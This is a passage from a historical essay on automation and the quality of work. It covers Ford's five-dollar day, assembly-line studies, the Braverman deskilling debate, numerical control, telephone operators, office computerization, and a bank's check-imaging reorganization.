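In 1913 Ford hired 50,448 people to keep an average of 13,623 at work, an annual turnover of 370 percent. On a typical day about a tenth of the workforce was absent. High turnover began before the moving assembly line, which is usually blamed for it. About 7,300 workers left in March 1913, before the first line started, and Raff and Summers point out that most production workers were still not on one at the end of the year. If the work drove people out, the cause was mostly the division of the work into tiny tasks, which came before the conveyor. Detroit workers also changed jobs often, and turnover of 200 percent was common in the city.

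That summer John Lee, a Ford manager, investigated why workers were unhappy. His list of reasons included long hours, low wages, bad housing, poor shop conditions and, perhaps most important, foremen who treated men badly. He didn't list monotony, though a manager may not have thought to ask about it. In October the company raised wages by 15 percent and stopped foremen from firing people at will. Turnover dropped that month, but seems to have risen sharply again in November and December.

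In January 1914 Ford cut the working day from nine hours to eight and raised minimum pay from about $2.34 a day to $5 for workers who qualified. According to *The Five Dollar Day*, a history of the scheme, half of the $5 counted as "profits", which a worker received only if his efficiency and home life met the company's standards. Inspectors visited workers' homes to look into drinking, gambling, cleanliness and savings. Women did not qualify, and neither did most men under 22.

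Twelve thousand men rushed the plant when the scheme began, and the police turned a fire hose on them in near-zero weather. Turnover fell to 54 percent in 1914 and 16 percent in 1915. The raise was not the only cause. Detroit was in a recession, when few workers quit their jobs, and the number of people on poor relief in its county more than tripled in two years.

The usual economic explanation for high pay in unpleasant jobs, that it compensates workers, covers only part of this case. Long lines of applicants had stood outside the plant before the raise, so $2.34 was enough to attract workers but not to keep them. If $5 had only made up for the tedium, there would have been no riot. Raff also concluded, in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, that the wage was more than these workers could earn elsewhere. Ford was extremely profitable, and Raff and Summers think it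 was partly sharing those profits with its workers. Few other employers could have made such an offer.

### What car workers told interviewers

In 1949 researchers from Yale began visiting workers from a new General Motors assembly plant in New England. For *The man on the assembly line*, Walker and Guest (1952) interviewed 180 of them at home, away from foremen and workmates. Most had come for the money, and they liked the pay and security. They disliked the job itself, above all its repetition and having the line set their pace. Walker and Guest also asked how many operations each worker performed and how interesting the job was.

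| Operations in the job | Workers | Found it very or fairly interesting |
|---|---|---|
| One | 57 | 33% |
| Two to five | 64 | 44% |
| More than five | 59 | 69% |

The workers had not ended up in these jobs at random, and some may have earned the more varied ones by being keener or staying longer. The pattern is still strong, and surprisingly little variety was enough to produce it, since even a six-operation job on a car line lasted only a minute or two.

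Kornhauser (1965), in *Mental health of the industrial worker*, asked whether such work did lasting harm. His team interviewed 407 men from 13 Detroit car plants in the early 1950s and scored their mental health from answers about anxiety, self-esteem, hostility, sociability, satisfaction with life and morale. Among men in their forties, 56 percent of skilled workers had good mental health by this measure, compared with 26 percent of those in repetitive semi-skilled jobs. The gap was larger among younger men. Good mental health was most closely linked to having a chance to use one's abilities.

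Kornhauser found that men in worse jobs had poorer mental health even when he compared men with similar schooling and childhood backgrounds. This weakens the objection that poorer mental health led men into worse jobs. But he relied on the men's memories of their childhoods and interviewed them only once, so he could not show how they had felt before taking their jobs.

British evidence suggests that some workers knew assembly-line work would be dull when they took it. McLennan's *Vauxhall Motors Limited* summarises a Cambridge University study of assemblers at a plant in Luton, where the line set the pace of short, repetitive, low-skilled jobs. John Goldthorpe, one of the sociologists who ran the study, found that many of the men had given up more interesting work for better pay and expected little else from the job. Their choice was reasonable, but it did not improve the work.

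### Bright and the automatic factory

By the 1950s engineers were linking machine tools so that an engine block could pass through dozens of operations without anyone lifting it. Writers such as the management theorist Peter Drucker hoped automation would remove the repetitive jobs the assembly line had created and leave people with skilled technical work. Early reports from car plants were mixed. The sociologist William Faunce interviewed 125 workers in a highly automated engine plant in Detroit. They did less heavy lifting than before but had to watch the machines constantly, had less say over their pace and found it harder to talk to one another.

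James Bright of Harvard Business School tested the hope more systematically. He visited 13 of the most automated production systems in the United States and published his results in 1958 as *Automation and Management*. His scale of mechanization has 17 levels, from bare hands to a machine that anticipates what is needed and adjusts itself. The levels are grouped by who or what is in control.

| Levels | What controls the work | What is left for the operator |
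|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | The worker, using hands, hand tools or hand-guided power tools | Effort, dexterity and judgement |
| 5 to 8 | The machine, following a fixed cycle | Loading, starting and watching |
| 9 to 11 | The machine measures the work and signals a problem | Responding to the signal |
| 12 to 17 | The machine measures the work and corrects itself | Occasional checks |

For each level, Bright judged how much a job demanded of the operator in a dozen respects, including physical effort, manual skill, education, responsibility and decision-making. Most of the demands rise over the first four levels, because a power tool under hand control is faster than a hand tool and leaves less room for error. They then level off and fall as the machine takes over first the motion, then the measuring and finally the correcting. For example, a lathe operator who guides the cutting tool by hand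 needs skill to cut a part to the right size, but no longer needs that skill when the lathe checks its own work and resets itself.

Some of the plants Bright studied needed more skilled maintenance workers, especially electricians, but the increase was smaller than managers had expected. He warned managers against asking operators for more education than their jobs required. Harry Braverman later used these findings to argue that managers deskill work. Bright's curve summarises his own judgement of plants chosen for being advanced, so its exact shape deserves little trust. The reasoning behind it is stronger, because a machine that controls itself needs less control from a person.

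### Blauner's curve

Robert Blauner, a sociologist at Berkeley, reached a more hopeful conclusion in his 1964 book *Alienation and Freedom*. By alienation he meant having no control over the work, seeing no purpose in it, belonging to no community at work, and being unable to express oneself in the job. He found that alienation was low among printers, who still practiced a craft, higher among textile workers, who minded machines, and highest on car assembly lines, but lower again in chemical plants.

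The operators of a chemical plant had less craft skill than printers, but they could move around and decide when to make their checks. They looked after expensive equipment as a team, and the process ran at its own speed, so nobody could hurry them by speeding up a belt. Blauner argued that responsibility replaced manual skill.

The data are thinner than the curve suggests. Much of the evidence came from a 1947 *Fortune* survey of about 3,000 factory workers, conducted by the pollster Elmo Roper. Fewer than 100 of them worked in chemicals, so Blauner added other people's case studies and 21 interviews at one chemical plant in California. The survey also classified workers by industry, and an industry contains many technologies. Blauner acknowledged that fewer than a fifth of manual workers in the car industry were on an assembly line. Southern textile workers complained less than their jobs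 would suggest, and he attributed this to the close mill towns they lived in. That is sensible, but it means that something other than machines affected the answers.

Blauner's curve is also weak evidence of how work changed over time, because he compared different people in different industries at about the same time, and nobody in the data moved from an assembly line to a chemical plant.

Jon Shepard later interviewed craftsmen and assembly-line workers in the car industry and people who monitored automated equipment in an oil refinery. The monitors were much less alienated than the line workers, as Blauner would have predicted. But monitors were only part of the workforce in process plants. In the 1970s, Theo Nichols and Huw Beynon studied a British fertiliser complex where the chemical reaction was automated but the packing was not. They reported in *Living with Capitalism* that for every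 man watching dials there was one maintaining the plant, one driving a lorry and two hauling bags or shovelling.

The sociologist Duncan Gallie compared four refineries belonging to one oil company, two in Britain and two in France, for his 1978 book *In Search of the New Working Class*. The refineries used similar technology, but the French workers were far more hostile to management, which Gallie attributed to differences in how managers and unions behaved. Workers in both countries disliked the shifts, which were unavoidable because the process never stops. A control room is probably a better place to work than an assembly line, but Blauner was wrong to expect the technology itself to bring harmony.

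Bright's curve ends with work that demands little of people, while Blauner's ends with work that suits them. Most of this seeming contradiction arises because they measured different things. Bright asked what a machine requires of its operator, and Blauner asked how much freedom and purpose workers had. A job can need little skill and still leave someone free to walk about and talk. The curves also use different scales. A man tightening bolts on a car line uses a hand tool or a simple power tool, which puts him near the bottom of Bright's scale, where skill should be rising. The line makes his job dull by dividing it up, and Bright's levels don't record how finely managers divide the work.

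Blauner and Bright disagree about responsibility. Blauner thought it grew as processes became automatic, while Bright thought it eventually shrank, because a machine that corrects its own mistakes leaves fewer for the operator to catch. Both may be right about the plants they saw. An operator in a 1950s chemical works still had to notice trouble and decide what to do, so the work was some way short of Bright's highest levels of mechanization. If that responsibility made the work good, further automation could remove it.

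### Redesigning the jobs

If dividing up the work had caused the trouble, employers could try recombining tasks without waiting for new machines. In the 1940s, IBM had machine operators in Endicott, New York, take over setting up their machines and inspecting the results from specialists. Charles Walker, who later studied the car workers, reported that quality improved and the operators found the job more interesting. The psychologist Frederick Herzberg described a trial among staff who answered shareholders' letters at a large corporation. The company let one group sign their own letters, and supervisors checked one in ten letters by its experienced writers instead of every one. After a few months, this group performed better and liked the job more than a group whose work had not changed. Björk (1975), in *An Experiment in Work Satisfaction*, described a similar effort at a Swedish plant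 where bored assembly workers were quitting or staying away.

The most famous American case was a pet-food plant that General Foods opened in Topeka, Kansas, in 1971. Teams divided the work among themselves, did their own quality checks and helped choose new members, and workers earned more for each job they learned. Engineers had estimated that the plant would need 110 people, but it ran with about 70. It is hard to say how much the redesign of the work contributed, because General Foods had picked the workers from several hundred applicants and the building and equipment were new. Within a few years, managers who disliked the scheme began taking back some decisions from the teams.

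In 1972 workers struck at the General Motors plant in Lordstown, Ohio, where the line ran at about 100 cars an hour. *Work in America* (1973), a report by a task force appointed by the US Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, named repetition and monotony as the main source of dissatisfaction at work. It recommended redesigning jobs on a large scale and relied on experiments like the one in Topeka. It also reported that 93 percent of urban university professors would choose the same work again, compared with 52 percent of skilled printers, 31 percent of textile workers and 16 percent of unskilled car workers.

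Those factory figures rank the trades much as Blauner did, but they aren't independent support, because they come from the same 1947 survey. In 1974 Robert Quinn and colleagues reviewed national surveys for the Department of Labor and found no real fall in job satisfaction since 1958. A large majority of workers still said they were satisfied. That doesn't settle whether the work was good, because people can be satisfied with a job that pays better than anything else they could get, which is roughly what the workers in New England had said about theirs.

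## The argument over deskilling, 1974 to 1990

In 1973 *Work in America* urged employers to redesign dull jobs. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) argued that employers had deliberately split up such jobs because divided work was cheaper and easier to control. Braverman had trained as a coppersmith in a Brooklyn shipyard and worked in steel plants before going into publishing. His book started a dispute among sociologists and historians known as the labour process debate, after Marx's term for the way people carry out their work.

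### Braverman's argument

The argument has five premises.

1. An employer buys a worker's time, not a fixed amount of work, and has to find a way of getting work out of that time.
2. Workers who know a trade decide how to do a job and how long it should take. To set the pace, managers must take over that knowledge and do the planning themselves.
3. Dividing a job also makes it cheaper, because the firm then pays skilled wages only for the few steps that need skill.
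4. Engineers know what managers want, so they design machines that less skilled people can run, even where another design would work.
5. Competition pushes firms that hold back into doing the same.

Braverman concluded that most work, in offices as well as factories, comes to need less knowledge and leaves less to the worker's judgement, while a small group does the planning.

His main evidence for the point about planning came from Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management. A machinist turning metal on a lathe had to choose the speed, depth of cut, tool shape and much else. Taylor counted 12 variables, spent 26 years on tens of thousands of tests, and put the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination. His machinists then had to follow instructions. "All possible brain work should be removed from the shop," Taylor wrote. This clearly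 shows what Taylor wanted, but it is weaker evidence of what most firms did.

Braverman also had to explain why Americans were staying in school longer if their jobs required less skill. The median worker had 10.6 years of schooling in 1948 and 12.4 by the end of the 1960s. He pointed out that Depression-era laws had kept teenagers out of the labour market, that the government had paid for veterans to study, and that employers had begun asking for diplomas because so many applicants had them. He also cited Ivar Berg's research on 125 branches of a New York bank, where those with better-educated staff tended to lose more employees and accounts. This evidence makes schooling a weaker measure of skill, but it doesn't show that jobs required less skill than before.

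The census also seemed to contradict Braverman. Craftsmen, machine operatives and labourers outside farming together made up about 36 percent of American workers in both 1900 and 1970, but many labouring jobs gave way to operatives' jobs, which the census ranked higher. Braverman replied that the ranking was arbitrary. Alba Edwards, whose categories also shape the findings on nineteenth-century factories, had treated anyone who tended a machine as semi-skilled. By that rule, a truck driver is more skilled than a man who could harness and manage a team of horses. According to the Department of Labor's handbook, people could learn the simplest semi-skilled jobs in a day.

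### Consent, labels and the craftsman

One objection was that employers need more from workers than obedience. The sociologist Michael Burawoy took a job as a machine operator in a Chicago engine plant and described it in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). The operators were on piece rates and treated each shift as a game they called "making out", in which they tried to beat the quota by enough to earn a bonus but not by so much that managers would raise the quota. The game made the day pass and got the engines built. Burawoy argued that managers can gain from leaving workers some choices, which Braverman's second premise doesn't allow for. The choices were small, though, and the game doesn't show that the work was skilled or interesting.

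Braverman described what managers planned but also said little about how workers responded. Critics answered with cases in which workers had blocked or changed the plans.

Others argued that skill is partly a label that people win or lose for reasons unrelated to the task. Between 1885 and the First World War, most Lancashire weavers were women, and their trade counted as semi-skilled. Schwarzkopf, in *Die soziale Konstruktion von Qualifikation*, compared their wages and abilities with this ranking and concluded that it was largely ideological, and that gender was an important part of the explanation. Braverman had made much the same complaint about the census. But if "semi-skilled" is partly a label, so is "craft", and some of the skill that craftsmen lost may have been the power to keep other people out of the trade.

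Starting from the craftsman also flatters the past. Only about one American worker in ten was a craftsman or foreman in 1900, so most of the people whose grandchildren ran machines in 1970 had not been machinists or shoemakers. Critics accused Braverman of nostalgia, although according to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) he had answered that charge in his introduction. He had a reasonable reply about farm workers, who fell from 17.7 percent of the workforce in 1900 to 1.7 percent in 1970. A hired hand who could plough, milk, mend fences and look after animals had a wider range of skills than someone feeding a machine. Braverman admitted that cotton pickers did not, and he had no count of how many farm workers were of each kind.

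### Who programs the machine?

Both sides studied machine tools, the lathes, drills and milling machines that cut metal into parts. A machinist traditionally read the drawing, worked out the cuts and guided the tool. Under numerical control, motors move the tool by following numerical instructions on a tape. The US Air Force paid for much of the early development, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working machine in 1952. Someone still has to write the program, and if the machinist writes it, the machinist still does most of the thinking.

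Braverman said this almost never happened. In his account, the machinist's work went to three lower-paid workers: a programmer at a desk, a woman who learned to punch tapes in a few days and earned little more than half a machinist's pay, and an operator who loaded the machine and watched it. He quoted a survey of firms that found training someone to make a part the old way cost 12 times as much as training them to make it with numerical control. At that ratio, four years of training would shrink to four months. He also thought dividing the work was unnecessary, because a machinist already had the knowledge to do the programming.

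The historian David Noble gave this account its fullest support in *Forces of Production* (2011), first published in 1984. He found that there had been another way to automate the machines. In the late 1940s, General Electric (GE) engineers built a system called record-playback. A machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the movements on magnetic tape, and the machine then replayed the tape to make copies. Each new part would have needed a machinist to make a new tape. GE stopped promoting the system after 1949. Earl Troup, a GE engineer, told Noble that record-playback left control of the machine with the machinist, whereas numerical control gave it to managers, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?"

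Noble reported other reasons why record-playback failed. The system was unfinished, and GE offered it only to machine-tool builders, who did not much want to make their own designs obsolete. It also could not cut shapes that were beyond a machinist's ability, and the Air Force wanted such shapes for aircraft. Noble replied that most metalworking jobs did not need them. His interviews are strong evidence that managers wanted control and that this counted against record-playback. It is less clear whether the system would have been as good as numerical control, since nobody paid to finish it.

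Managers did try to use numerical control as Braverman described. Noble cites a 1969 study by Earl Lundgren of seven Midwestern plants, where managers in every one intended to move as much planning as possible from the shop to the office. What happened next depended partly on the workers. In 1960 General Motors put a tape-controlled drill into a Detroit plant and gave the programming to an engineer outside the union. The union argued that toolmakers had always planned such work. An arbitrator agreed in 1961, and the company had to return the programming to the toolmakers. The machine was the same before and after the ruling, so it can't have been the machine that decided who did the thinking. (Noble calls this a rare victory, and the same union later failed to keep similar work at Ford.)

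At its aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, GE discovered how much it still depended on its operators. It paid operators of the new tape-controlled lathes two grades below those on ordinary lathes, though they often made the same parts, because it believed the tape had made their skill unnecessary. But new programs nearly always contained errors, and the operator had to notice them, check the measurements and allow for worn tools. The low pay drove experienced people away, and scrap piled up. Some managers quietly paid two operators the higher rate to get more output. When the others found out in October 1964, they walked off the job, and the strike spread to about 600 people and lasted a week.

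GE later tried a program that gave operators more responsibility. Noble attributes the change to the cost of the equipment. An expensive machine loses money whenever it is idle, so saving a little on the operator's pay is not worthwhile if it leads to more stoppages. This was a version of Burawoy's objection, though Noble shared most of Braverman's views. He still thought GE hoped to learn enough from the operators to need fewer of them.

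Aircraft plants may not have been typical, however. In the New York Review of Books in December 1984, B. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company, wrote that small workshops used about 90 percent of numerically controlled machines and left the programming to experienced machinists. He had never seen the switch to these machines succeed any other way. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied with a 1983 trade inventory in which plants with more than 100 employees held 60 percent of the machines. That refutes Kuttner's figure, but smaller plants still held 40 percent, and their share was growing as prices fell.

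For *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization*, Maryellen Kelley used a national survey from 1986 and 1987 in which production managers at a random sample of large and small plants in 21 industries answered questions about programmable machines. She asked whether costs, technology, pay and promotion rules, union relations, and the kind of organization a plant belonged to explained which workplaces let blue-collar workers write programs. In *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, she concluded that neither Braverman's picture nor its opposite fitted American plants, because white-collar and blue-collar workers shared control of the programming.

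Kelley's evidence is better than Noble's for judging how common the split was by the late 1980s, because she sampled the whole country and he studied a few large firms. Her findings do not contradict his history. The early machines were so expensive that few firms bought them without help from the Air Force, and the choices those firms made in the 1950s did not necessarily constrain a small workshop 30 years later. Kelley's answers also came from managers, who may have described programming as shared when a machinist would have said he only corrected other people's mistakes.

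Even where operators kept some programming, the work could become less absorbing. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, visited firms for a 1984 report. It found that running a numerically controlled machine was less challenging than running a conventional one, while maintenance had become more challenging. Some jobs had also become very stressful.

### How both sides could be right

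By the early 1980s the evidence seemed to conflict. Case studies of particular trades, especially those that Braverman had inspired, often found deskilling, while studies based on national occupational statistics found little change or a modest rise in skill. Spenner (1983), in *Deciphering Prometheus*, attributed much of this conflict to study design. Case studies miss composition effects, the shifts in employment between occupations, which national figures include. Spenner also found that the case studies varied, with large rises in skill in some places and large falls in others.

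A hypothetical economy of 100 workers illustrates how a trade can lose skill while the average skill of all workers stays stable. In this example, the months of training a job needs represent its skill.

| | Workers before | Months of training before | Workers after | Months of training after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinists, later machine operators | 20 | 48 | 20 | 4 |
| Labourers | 60 | 2 | 44 | 2 |
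| Technicians and engineers | 20 | 60 | 36 | 60 |
| Average of all 100 | | 22.8 | | 23.3 |

A researcher studying a machine shop finds that machinists' training has fallen from four years to four months. Another, using figures for the whole economy, finds that average skill has risen slightly. The machinists' shorter training lowers the average by 8.8 months, but the composition effect, with 16 fewer labourers and 16 more technicians and engineers, raises it by 9.3 months.

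Both are correct, but neither answers Braverman's question about the "mass of workers". He compared using an average to saying that a man with one foot in the fire and the other in ice water is comfortable on average. In the table, the number of people whose jobs need less than five months' training rises from 60 to 64, even though the average improves.

The national researcher can also go wrong by relying on job titles. If the shop still calls its operators machinists, and the researcher scores them by that title, they still count as needing 48 months, and the average appears to rise to 32.1. This was a real danger because many American studies, like Gray's work on electrification, took their scores from the Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, whose staff carried over many ratings from one edition to the next. New titles can mislead as well. *The Upgrading and Downgrading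 of Occupations* (1988) criticised case studies, mainly of clerical work, for treating everyone in an occupation as alike and overlooking shifts in the boundaries between neighbouring occupations. If a shop's best machinists become "programmers", the remaining machinists look less skilled even if nobody's abilities or tasks have changed.

In *The Deskilling Controversy*, Paul Attewell (1987) criticised the theory, evidence and methods behind Braverman's thesis. One problem of method is selection, since researchers looking for deskilling tend to visit trades known to have suffered it. In *What is skill?* (1990), Attewell argued that the debate was deadlocked partly because scholars defined skill differently. Some sociologists treat skill as a measurable property of a task, such as the training it takes. Others think that nearly all human activity takes great ability, which people stop noticing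 once it is common. Followers of Max Weber look at how occupations restrict entry to raise their standing, while Marxists ask whether workers understand and direct what they do. Driving a truck might be semi-skilled by the first standard, a remarkable feat by the second and, if a dispatcher chooses the route, degraded by the Marxist one.

### What each side gave up, and what nobody had measured

Braverman had conceded more at the outset than his critics usually acknowledged. He accepted that the scientific content of production had risen on average and that the number of positions requiring special skills was growing, but he denied that most workers shared in either change. Vallas (1990), in *The Concept of Skill*, thought that recent theorists had been too quick to dismiss deskilling, because the findings were still inconclusive. He granted that case studies cannot measure changes in the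 mix of occupations, but still considered them important. National figures gave little support to the strongest form of the thesis, that work as a whole was losing skill, but evidence from machine shops gave a good deal of support to the weaker claim that employers often use machines to take planning away from workers.

That weaker claim is mostly about autonomy. Spenner reported in *Skill* (1990) that researchers were coming to agree that skill had two dimensions, the complexity of the work and the worker's autonomy, or control over it. Most national studies had tracked complexity and barely covered autonomy, so they could miss a loss of it.

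The debate had even less evidence on effort. Few national surveys had asked workers the same questions about pace and pressure over many years, so the debate relied on testimony. John Glavin, a machinist at Westinghouse in the 1960s, told an official of his union that numerical control had made him a production clerk, a programmer and an inspector as well as a machinist. The union was fighting a cut in the grade for such jobs and had reason to stress how demanding they were. But Glavin also said he went home tired "because you can never let down", which none of the skill ratings would have recorded.

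## Telephone exchanges, offices and banks, 1920 to 2010

The deskilling debate was mostly about male machinists, but machines also took over much of the work women did at switchboards, typewriters and desks. Economists have traced both the telephone operators who lost their jobs and the younger women who would otherwise have become operators.

### From switchboard to dial

In 1920 most Americans with a telephone could not dial a number. They told an operator who they wanted to call, and she connected the two lines by plugging a cord into a switchboard. She worked at speed for hours at a time, but the job was still desirable. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) cites former operators who thought it paid better than factory work and offered more challenge and human contact.

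The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most US telephone exchanges, and operators once made up more than half its workforce. Inventors had a working automatic switch by the early 1890s, but AT&T began installing them only in the late 1910s and did not finish until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the eventual change mainly to the growth of the network. Each new subscriber added a possible connection to every existing one, and the cost of operators rose steeply.

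Turning a telephone's dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange to connect the two lines. AT&T still needed operators for long-distance, information and emergency calls. These were more complicated than local calls, so the company wanted better-trained and more experienced women to handle them. The remaining work's higher skill requirements fit the claim that automation made it better, but there was less of it, and the new job of maintaining the switches went to men. Between 1920 and 1940, the share of telephone company operators aged 16 to 25 fell from 69 percent to 28 percent.

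To find out what happened to everyone else, Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities that changed over to dial at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not change until 1939. They collected the dates from AT&T's archives and thousands of local newspaper reports, and concentrated on cities with no more than 100,000 people, which usually changed all at once. Of 2,846 such cities, 261 had changed by 1940. Larger cities tended to change earlier, so they adjusted for population.

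Tracing the operators was harder, because most women changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online, which link a woman's census records before and after marriage. They found 27,473 operators in the census ten years later. They compared these women with neighbours of a similar age and background who had also been working, and then compared that gap between cities that changed to dial and cities that did not. The table gives the estimated effect of the change to dial, in percentage points.

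| Ten years later | Aged 16 to 20 | Aged 21 to 25 | Aged 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone company operator | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
| Working at all | −4.1 | −2.6 | −6.6 |
| In a lower-paying occupation, if working | +7.4 | +12.5 | +9.0 |

The −2.6 estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Women over 25 were the most likely to have made a career of the job, and they lost the most. The effects on younger women look small partly because many of them would have left paid work within ten years anyway.

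The change to dial left the women who were still working in occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less. This measure uses each occupation's median pay for women in 1940, so it misses anyone who took a worse job under the same title. It also doesn't cover hours or how interesting the work was. A government survey published in 1933 covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops, in offices or on private switchboards. Many had been unemployed for a time and earned less afterwards.

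Younger women adjusted much better. In the cities that changed to dial, the next generation of women aged 16 to 25 was just as likely to have a job. About 1.5 in every 100 working women of that age would have been operators. Growth in other jobs made up for the loss, including about 0.5 per 100 in secretarial work and 0.8 per 100 in restaurant work. Teenagers were more likely to end up in restaurants, so the typical pay of the occupations held by women aged 16 to 20 fell by about 2 percent. The wage records are too sparse to rule out a 10 percent change in wages in either direction.

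Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for women whom the telephone company no longer hired. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the change to dial did reduce young women's employment where the first years of the Great Depression were most severe.

### Punching cards and typing in pools

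Large offices began buying computers in the 1950s. The sociologist Ida Hoos spent two years studying 19 organizations around San Francisco that had bought them, and published her findings in 1960 and 1961. The computers took over posting, checking, filing and calculating. She estimated that they created about one job for every five they eliminated. Many of the new jobs were in keypunching, which meant typing figures all day on a machine that recorded them as holes in cards. Supervisors could measure output by counting the cards, and the job offered no path to promotion.

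Her ratio covers only the offices that bought computers. Clerical employment kept growing nationally through the 1960s, so a displaced clerk had a better chance of finding another clerical job than a hand spinner had of finding more spinning work, though the new job was not necessarily as good. Floyd Mann and Lawrence Williams followed a similar change in the accounting and sales departments of a large utility. After the change, rules governed decisions that clerks had made for themselves, and both individuals and groups had less say over their pace.

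Word processing machines, which stored text so that a typist could correct it without retyping the page, gave managers a reason to split up the secretary's job. Many companies put the typing into a central pool and left the telephone, the diary and the filing with an "administrative" secretary. The typists in the pool did nothing but type all day, and some machines counted their lines. This was close to what Braverman had predicted. EDP Analyzer's *The Human Side of Office Automation* (1982), a trade report for computer managers, warned that many office workers and unions saw the new systems as a continuation of the assembly line.

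The typing pools did not last, because cheap personal computers moved typing back to secretaries and, increasingly, to their bosses. Insurance companies went through a similar reversal, which Barbara Baran described in the mid-1980s. Producing a policy had once taken a chain of clerks who coded the application, worked out the premium, typed the policy and filed it. The first computers made the chain longer, since somebody had to key everything in. Later, a clerk with a terminal could enter the application once, and the computer would price and print the policy. Insurers then merged the clerical jobs into one and added some simple decisions that underwriters, who judge risks, used to make.

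The merged jobs were more varied and needed more knowledge, but there were fewer of them, and insurers preferred to give them to better-educated clerks. The data-entry clerks lost their jobs, and Baran noted that many of them were women from ethnic minorities. Even the clerks who gained variety complained that they were doing part of an underwriter's work without an underwriter's pay, and the intermediate jobs through which a clerk might once have become an underwriter were disappearing.

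The design of the computer system mattered even when the job was the same. In *Computer Mediated Work*, Turner (1984) compared 620 claims representatives at the US Social Security Administration who did the same job with different computer interfaces, and found that their strain varied with the interface.

The trend in telephone work seems to have changed direction over time. In *New Technology, Job Content, and Worker Alienation* (1988), Vallas combined occupational statistics for the American communications industry with a survey of what workers' jobs involved. Skill requirements rose between 1950 and 1980. After that, jobs in the more automated workplaces tended to involve less autonomy and less thinking. The later finding comes from comparing workplaces, so it is weaker evidence of change over time than the earlier one. Still, it suggests that the first decades of automation in an industry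 can be a poor guide to the next.

### Automating and informating

Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School offered an explanation for such differences in her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. Managers can use a computer to automate, by which she meant building a worker's judgement into the program so that the job needs less of it. But a computer that runs a process also records what happens. If managers share that record, workers can use it to understand and improve the process, which Zuboff called "informating".

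One of the workplaces Zuboff studied was an insurance office that handled dental claims. Clerks there had needed to know the rules of many insurance plans, and had walked to the files and talked to one another while they worked. After the company put the rules into a computer, they sat at a terminal, keyed in claims and tried to meet production targets. Zuboff asked clerks to draw themselves before and after the change. One drawing showed a woman with a cork in her mouth, blinders over her eyes and chains on her arms.

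At a paper mill, by contrast, managers gave machine operators a system that showed the cost of steam, chemicals and other supplies as the paper ran, and operators used it to find savings. Some managers were uneasy because deciding how to cut costs had been their job. Zuboff thought this unease was a big reason companies automated work when they could have used the technology to give workers more information.

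Clerks who are angry about new targets will probably draw angry pictures, and Zuboff had no comparable offices without the new system to set the drawings against. Her distinction is still useful because it separates two things that are both called "computerization", and it explains why skill can rise in one computerized workplace and fall in another with much the same equipment.

Kraut, Dumais and Koch (1989), in *Computerization, Productivity, and Quality of Work-Life*, separately measured aspects of work that the deskilling debate had tended to lump together. They studied customer service representatives at a large utility before and after it moved its customer records onto a computer. The job got worse in skill and interest because the work became simpler and less challenging, but it got better in intensity because the representatives felt less pressure. They were also happier at work.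 Braverman's followers and their opponents could each have accurately cited part of this result. One utility can't show which combination of changes is typical, but the study makes it hard to assume that deskilling must make workers unhappy.

### One bank, two floors

The best evidence that managers have a choice comes from *Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002), a study of a large American bank given the pseudonym Cabot Bank. Its customers deposited 2.8 million checks a day. In 1994 the bank began photographing each check and storing the image on a central computer, where any authorized employee could view it. Software also read the amounts. The bank used this technology in two departments of the same building, and the jobs in them changed in opposite directions.

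The downstairs department processed ordinary deposits. Before the change, a proof machine operator took a bundle of checks, removed the staples, turned the checks to face the same way and keyed in each amount. She then compared the total with the deposit slip and looked for the error if they didn't match. By 1999 the software could read the amounts on about 57 percent of the checks. Managers divided the rest of her work among three jobs.

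| Job | Work | Workers per million checks | Hourly pay (1998 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof machine operator, 1988 | All of it | 67 | $10.03 |
| Check preparer, 1998 | Removing staples, facing checks the same way | 16 | $9.51 |
| Keyer, 1998 | Typing amounts the software could not read | 15 | $10 plus a bonus |
| Image balancer, 1998 | Finding out why a deposit did not add up | 22 | $11.00 |

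Image balancers did the most demanding of the old tasks, and most of the proof machine operators managed the switch to this job after 36 hours of classes and two weeks of help from a colleague. Preparers still removed staples by hand, because machines could not. The best keyers earned $13.50 an hour with their bonuses, but the computer now measured their speed, and better software was already reducing the need for them. Average pay per worker rose by between 2 and 12 percent, depending on how large a typical bonus was, while each person's work became narrower.

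Upstairs, the exceptions department dealt with the 3 percent of checks that had problems, such as an overdrawn account or a suspicious signature. Before the change, its jobs were narrow. One group of clerks verified signatures, another handled orders to stop payment, and a third handled overdrafts. All of them wasted much of the day searching boxes for paper checks. One manager said, "People checked their brains at the door." Each year, 30 percent of the clerks left.

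A customer who was short of cash might write several checks and then ask the bank to stop them. Each check could go to three clerks, none of whom knew what the others were doing, and the bank could wrongly charge two fees. Managers held focus groups with the clerks, who wanted to divide the work by customer account so that one person handled every problem with an account. The bank agreed and gave the clerks 80 hours of training.

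The department at Cabot, a bank, needed 650 people to handle 65,000 exceptions a day. The reorganization cut that to 530 before check images arrived, and the number fell to 470 once they did. Two thirds of the saving therefore came from redesigning the jobs, which the bank could have done years earlier. Managers said they had been too busy absorbing the banks Cabot had bought.

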